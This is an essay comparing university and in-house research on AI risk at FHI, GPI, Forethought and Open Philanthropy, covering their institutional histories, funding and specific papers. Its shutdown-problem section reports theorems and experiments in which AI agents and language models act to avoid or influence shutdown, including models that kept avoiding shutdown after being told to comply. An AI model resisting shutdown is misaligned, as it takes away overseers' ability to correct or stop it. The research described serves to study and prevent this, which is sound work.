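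FHI had also made itself hard to work with. Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Staff annoyed the university by using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former employee, wrote that the institute's uncooperativeness constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter, he criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of the relationship with Oxford. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its main funder, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

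In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996. It cleared him that August and accepted his apology as sincere. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says university officials told him they lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the decision.

GPI's experience makes it harder to blame FHI's freeze on university rules alone. GPI belonged to the same faculty, worked in the same building and had some of the same funders, yet it kept hiring philosophers during the freeze. Ough describes GPI as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued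 "cool ideas that could improve the world".

So Oxford could accommodate this sort of research when it resembled philosophy and its managers got on with the faculty. FHI met neither condition, and two institutes are too few to show which mattered more. FHI's history gives a funder little reason to avoid Oxford for a paper on population ethics, but some reason to look elsewhere if it wants software engineers to start forecasting a pandemic next month.

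### Forethought Research

Forethought Research is an attempt to do FHI's kind of work without a university. Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started it in mid-2024 and announced it in 2025. MacAskill came from Oxford and Davidson from Open Philanthropy, while Dalton, the director, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They took over the Forethought Foundation's legal and administrative structure and kept its name. Forethought compares its style to that of FHI and the worldview investigations team. Its Oxford office is in Trajan House, where FHI spent its last years.

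Forethought's founders meant to keep it small. They promised senior researchers freedom to follow their own instincts, and said they would judge ideas by importance and plausibility, even if the ideas sounded like science fiction. The group writes mainly for specialists in think tanks, AI companies and government, and publishes mostly on its own website. By its own count, it published more than 20 research papers in its first year. A philosopher at GPI could wait much of that time for one journal's decision. But Thorstad's objection fully applies, since no editor outside Forethought can reject a paper.

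The staff know that this has a drawback. One research fellow, six weeks into the job, praised the independence and frequent feedback but worried that the group was "a bit of an echo chamber" of people with unusual and highly correlated views about the future. The fellow, who had previously done empirical research, also missed being able to find out quickly whether an idea was any good. Another researcher thought the team drew too heavily on a narrow set of views about AI. A colleague agreed that most of the team held similar views but doubted that this came from deference. MacAskill replied that the team disagreed about plenty, including the risk of an AI takeover, whether to pause AI development and whether moral truths exist.

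The philosopher of science had warned of something close to this in 2018. Forethought hoped to recruit people with other views in its next hiring round, but only within limits. One staff member expected that working with people whose basic assumptions about AI were entirely different would be frustrating and unproductive, and preferred to invite them for a week or so. A university department has less control over this, because its permanent staff may include philosophers who think longtermism is nonsense.

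Forethought also depends on a small number of donors. Two unnamed wealthy individuals initially gave it enough to last until about March 2026. By late 2025 it had enough to last until mid-December 2026, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026, or $5.1 million if it could expand, and was seeking $3.9 million to fund the larger plan until June 2027. Even the smaller budget comes to roughly $317,000 per full-time post, so the research is still expensive outside a university.

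Coefficient Giving assessed the group and recommended it to other donors, but Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, did not fund it. Dalton wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* (2025) that the work did not fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time, but that he could not speak to its reasons. No university faculty can freeze such a group's hiring, but a change in one foundation's preferences can have much the same effect.

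Forethought seems to have found more money since, as it would be unlikely to plan so far ahead with only two months' funding left. By the summer of 2026 it had 15 staff, up from nine the previous autumn, and a second office in Berkeley. Its *Operations Associate / Manager* advertisement offered a permanent job, with offers due in early October, and mentioned plans to help people found new organisations based on its research.

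## What each route produced on AI, and what that shows

Staff at GPI and at Open Philanthropy worked on AI during the same years, sometimes on related questions. Comparing their papers gives a rough idea of whether in-house research was more useful for decisions, whether university research was more careful and independent, and how much longer the university route took.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

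In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), GPI philosopher Elliott Thornley studies how to build an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

He proved three theorems about why this is hard. Under conditions that seem fairly innocuous, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about later results, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Patience therefore makes agents useful but also harder to shut down.

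Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed a solution in which the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is its whole run from start to shutdown. It may prefer whichever of two ten-step runs earns its user more money, but it should have no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, however good the longer one is. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always picks it and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

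Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

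An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it yields 1.2. The kind of agent Thornley wants compares the options separately for each time shutdown could come. If it comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it comes late, 3 instead of 2. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to people.

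To get this result, Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, a customer with no preference among five ice cream flavours wouldn't bribe the shop to rig the wheel that picks one. The proof also applies only if the agent loses something by resisting. Otherwise, it doesn't establish what the agent will do.

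### The training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train this behaviour into simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. Each game ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the end. The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward in round i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

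where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could have collected in a game of that length, k is the number of lengths available, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. After two long games, a third long one earns 0.9 times the agent's score, while a short one earns about 1.1 times. The agent can't observe which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

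*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On unfamiliar grids, the specially trained agents collected 74 percent of the coin value available for their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for ordinary agents. The team had not expected an improvement and suspects that random choice stops the agents from memorising their training grids.

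The language models faced a harder test. In one scenario, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The model can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent by spending time on a script, but this lowers the score by two points whether the shutdown is early or late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should decline.

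An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that training sharply reduced the share of scenarios in which a model's most likely answer was to pay to influence shutdown. The share fell from 59 percent to about zero for one model and from 53 percent to about zero for another. In October 2026 the team announced that the order of the answer options had partly driven some of these results. It reran the test on four other models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. In the corrected version, specially trained models still paid in 66 to 93 percent of answers, compared with 86 to 98 percent after ordinary training. When paying brought only a small gain, specially trained models paid in 45 to 73 percent of answers, compared with 71 to 93 percent after ordinary training.

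So the training improves models, but not enough for anyone to rely on it yet. The correction also complicates the case for peer review, because the team found the problem by rechecking its own paper.

Thorstad (2026) raised a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request can change what the agent does. His dog, for example, would happily eat something revolting on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want will take that into account. Anyone who uses the theorem as evidence of existential risk must also show that future agents won't care what people want.

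Thorstad found the experimental evidence thin too. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 percent or less in two of them, but only to 72 percent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

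These points weaken the theorems as evidence of danger. They matter less for the training method, which Thornley intends as a fallback for agents that turn out not to care what people want. Thorstad's objection to what the method sacrifices is more serious. An agent with no preference about how long it runs will pass up a longer run half the time, even when it could do a great deal of good with the extra time, and the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, and they plan to test it.

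### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction is worth accepting for the wealth that AI could bring. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual chance of killing everyone, though he calls his risk figures "completely made up".

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so this ratio rises. Jones shows that society should keep using AI until the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is ten.

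How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks (the curvature of utility). With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Raising the ratio from six to ten requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With more curvature (a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, of 2), wellbeing has a ceiling, and the ratio reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the target ratio drops to five, which is below today's six, so society should not start.

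In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain is in years of life, which are also what extinction would destroy.

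If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. This result is awkward for longtermists, but it depends partly on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people would reject this assumption, which could lower the acceptable risk.

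A government could not derive a policy from these tables, but it could learn which disagreements matter. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, came closer to a recommendation. He found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

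Open Philanthropy's grants should not get credit for this work. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists *The A.I. Dilemma* among its publications but marks Jones as an affiliate. He began the calculations out of curiosity, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. He had no funding to disclose. He did present the paper in Oxford and thanked several economists connected with GPI for comments, which fits Vivalt's idea of a network.

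### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

GPI paid for Thorstad's time. He said on the podcast Into AI Safety (*Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*) that he came to the subject mostly because it was a job. He greatly admired Greaves, and part of his postdoc was on longtermism. In 2022 he wrote a paper attacking an idea behind much of the movement's spending on AI.

The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will learn to improve themselves, that each improvement will speed up the next, and that the systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad focused on the assumption that growth would keep accelerating. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. It now takes about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s, according to a study that Charles Jones co-wrote.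 A single slow step can also hold back progress, as can limits on energy and materials. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have often brought only steady gains on tasks such as chess.

The first version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". The version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. Good referees ask for this sort of change, but the reason for it is not public. GPI also publicised the argument among effective altruists through Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024).

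The hypothesis looks stronger now than it did in 2022, because AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Thorstad's doubt was that a company could automate much of its research and still find that each improvement takes more work than the last. Recent progress alone can't settle this, since companies have also been buying far more chips. The best evidence would be progress that kept speeding up while the supply of chips stayed level. A more recent talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, argued that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

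### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy shared a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. A low estimate came from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, roughly 10²⁴ operations. A very high one came from the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected chip prices, algorithmic progress and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training. Her median estimate was about 2050.

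In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and even that looks late given what AI can do at the end of 2026. The original estimate looks too late partly because she expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, this halving takes about eight months.

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith reached his estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI systems that seek power by multiplying six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before. He estimated a 65 percent chance that building advanced AI agents that can plan would be feasible by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that making them safe would be much harder than making unsafe but attractive ones at 40 percent. He then estimated a 65 percent chance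 that some would seek power in very damaging ways, a 40 percent chance that this would grow until humanity lost control, and a 95 percent chance that losing control would be an existential catastrophe.

The total is sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five brings it to 12 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022.

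Tom Davidson followed his report on explosive growth with a model of how fast AI would advance once it could do much of the work humans do. In 2023 he gave even odds that AI would go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. In 2025, at Forethought, he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year. Their model depends on Thorstad's question. Progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the quality of AI software, and otherwise it slows down.

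Cotra and Carlsmith both substantially changed their main estimates within two years. This matters less to a funder than to a scientist. Someone who acted on the 2020 timelines would have prepared for AI too slowly, but still sooner than most people did.

### Speed and use

| Work | First public version | Journal or book |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley, shutdown theorems | November 2023 (talk) | June 2024 |
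| Thornley and colleagues, grid experiments | June 2024 | December 2025 |
| Jones, growth and extinction | May 2023 (lecture) | December 2024 |
| Thorstad, singularity | November 2022 | By May 2024 |
| Cotra, timelines | September 2020 | None |
| Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | April 2021 | 2025 (shorter version) |
| Davidson, explosive growth | June 2021 | None |

Journals took up to about a year and a half, which is not bad for philosophy and economics, but they can take far longer. Jones cited a 2020 version of Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey on economic growth and AI, which was still forthcoming when GPI closed five years later. Economists have begun to work around these delays. The Indian newspaper DT Next reported that the National Bureau of Economic Research was collecting papers from an AI conference into a book because journal review could take years.

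But hardly anyone had to wait for journal publication, since the drafts were already public. GPI lost more time by starting work on AI late. Cotra's report was out by 2020, while most of GPI's papers on AI risk date from 2023 or later.

The in-house reports also have the clearest record of use. Karnofsky relied on Cotra's work when he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent, and his organisation was making grants on that basis. On the university side, GPI's list includes a submission to the United Nations for its interim report on governing AI, but this doesn't show that the submission changed anything. Cullen and colleagues describe how AI companies could adopt their training method but don't name any that have.

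The two routes also influenced each other. Jones cited Davidson's growth report and thanked him for comments, so at least one leading economist read in-house research that had not been published in a journal. The shorter version of Carlsmith's report appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, although Thorstad had found the original's estimate far too high.

Some of the university work continued after GPI closed. Thornley is now at MIT, and the language-model experiments and Thorstad's reply to the theorems both came out in 2026. Open Philanthropy's grants helped pay for the years in which the two philosophers developed these ideas, but other institutions have supported them since.
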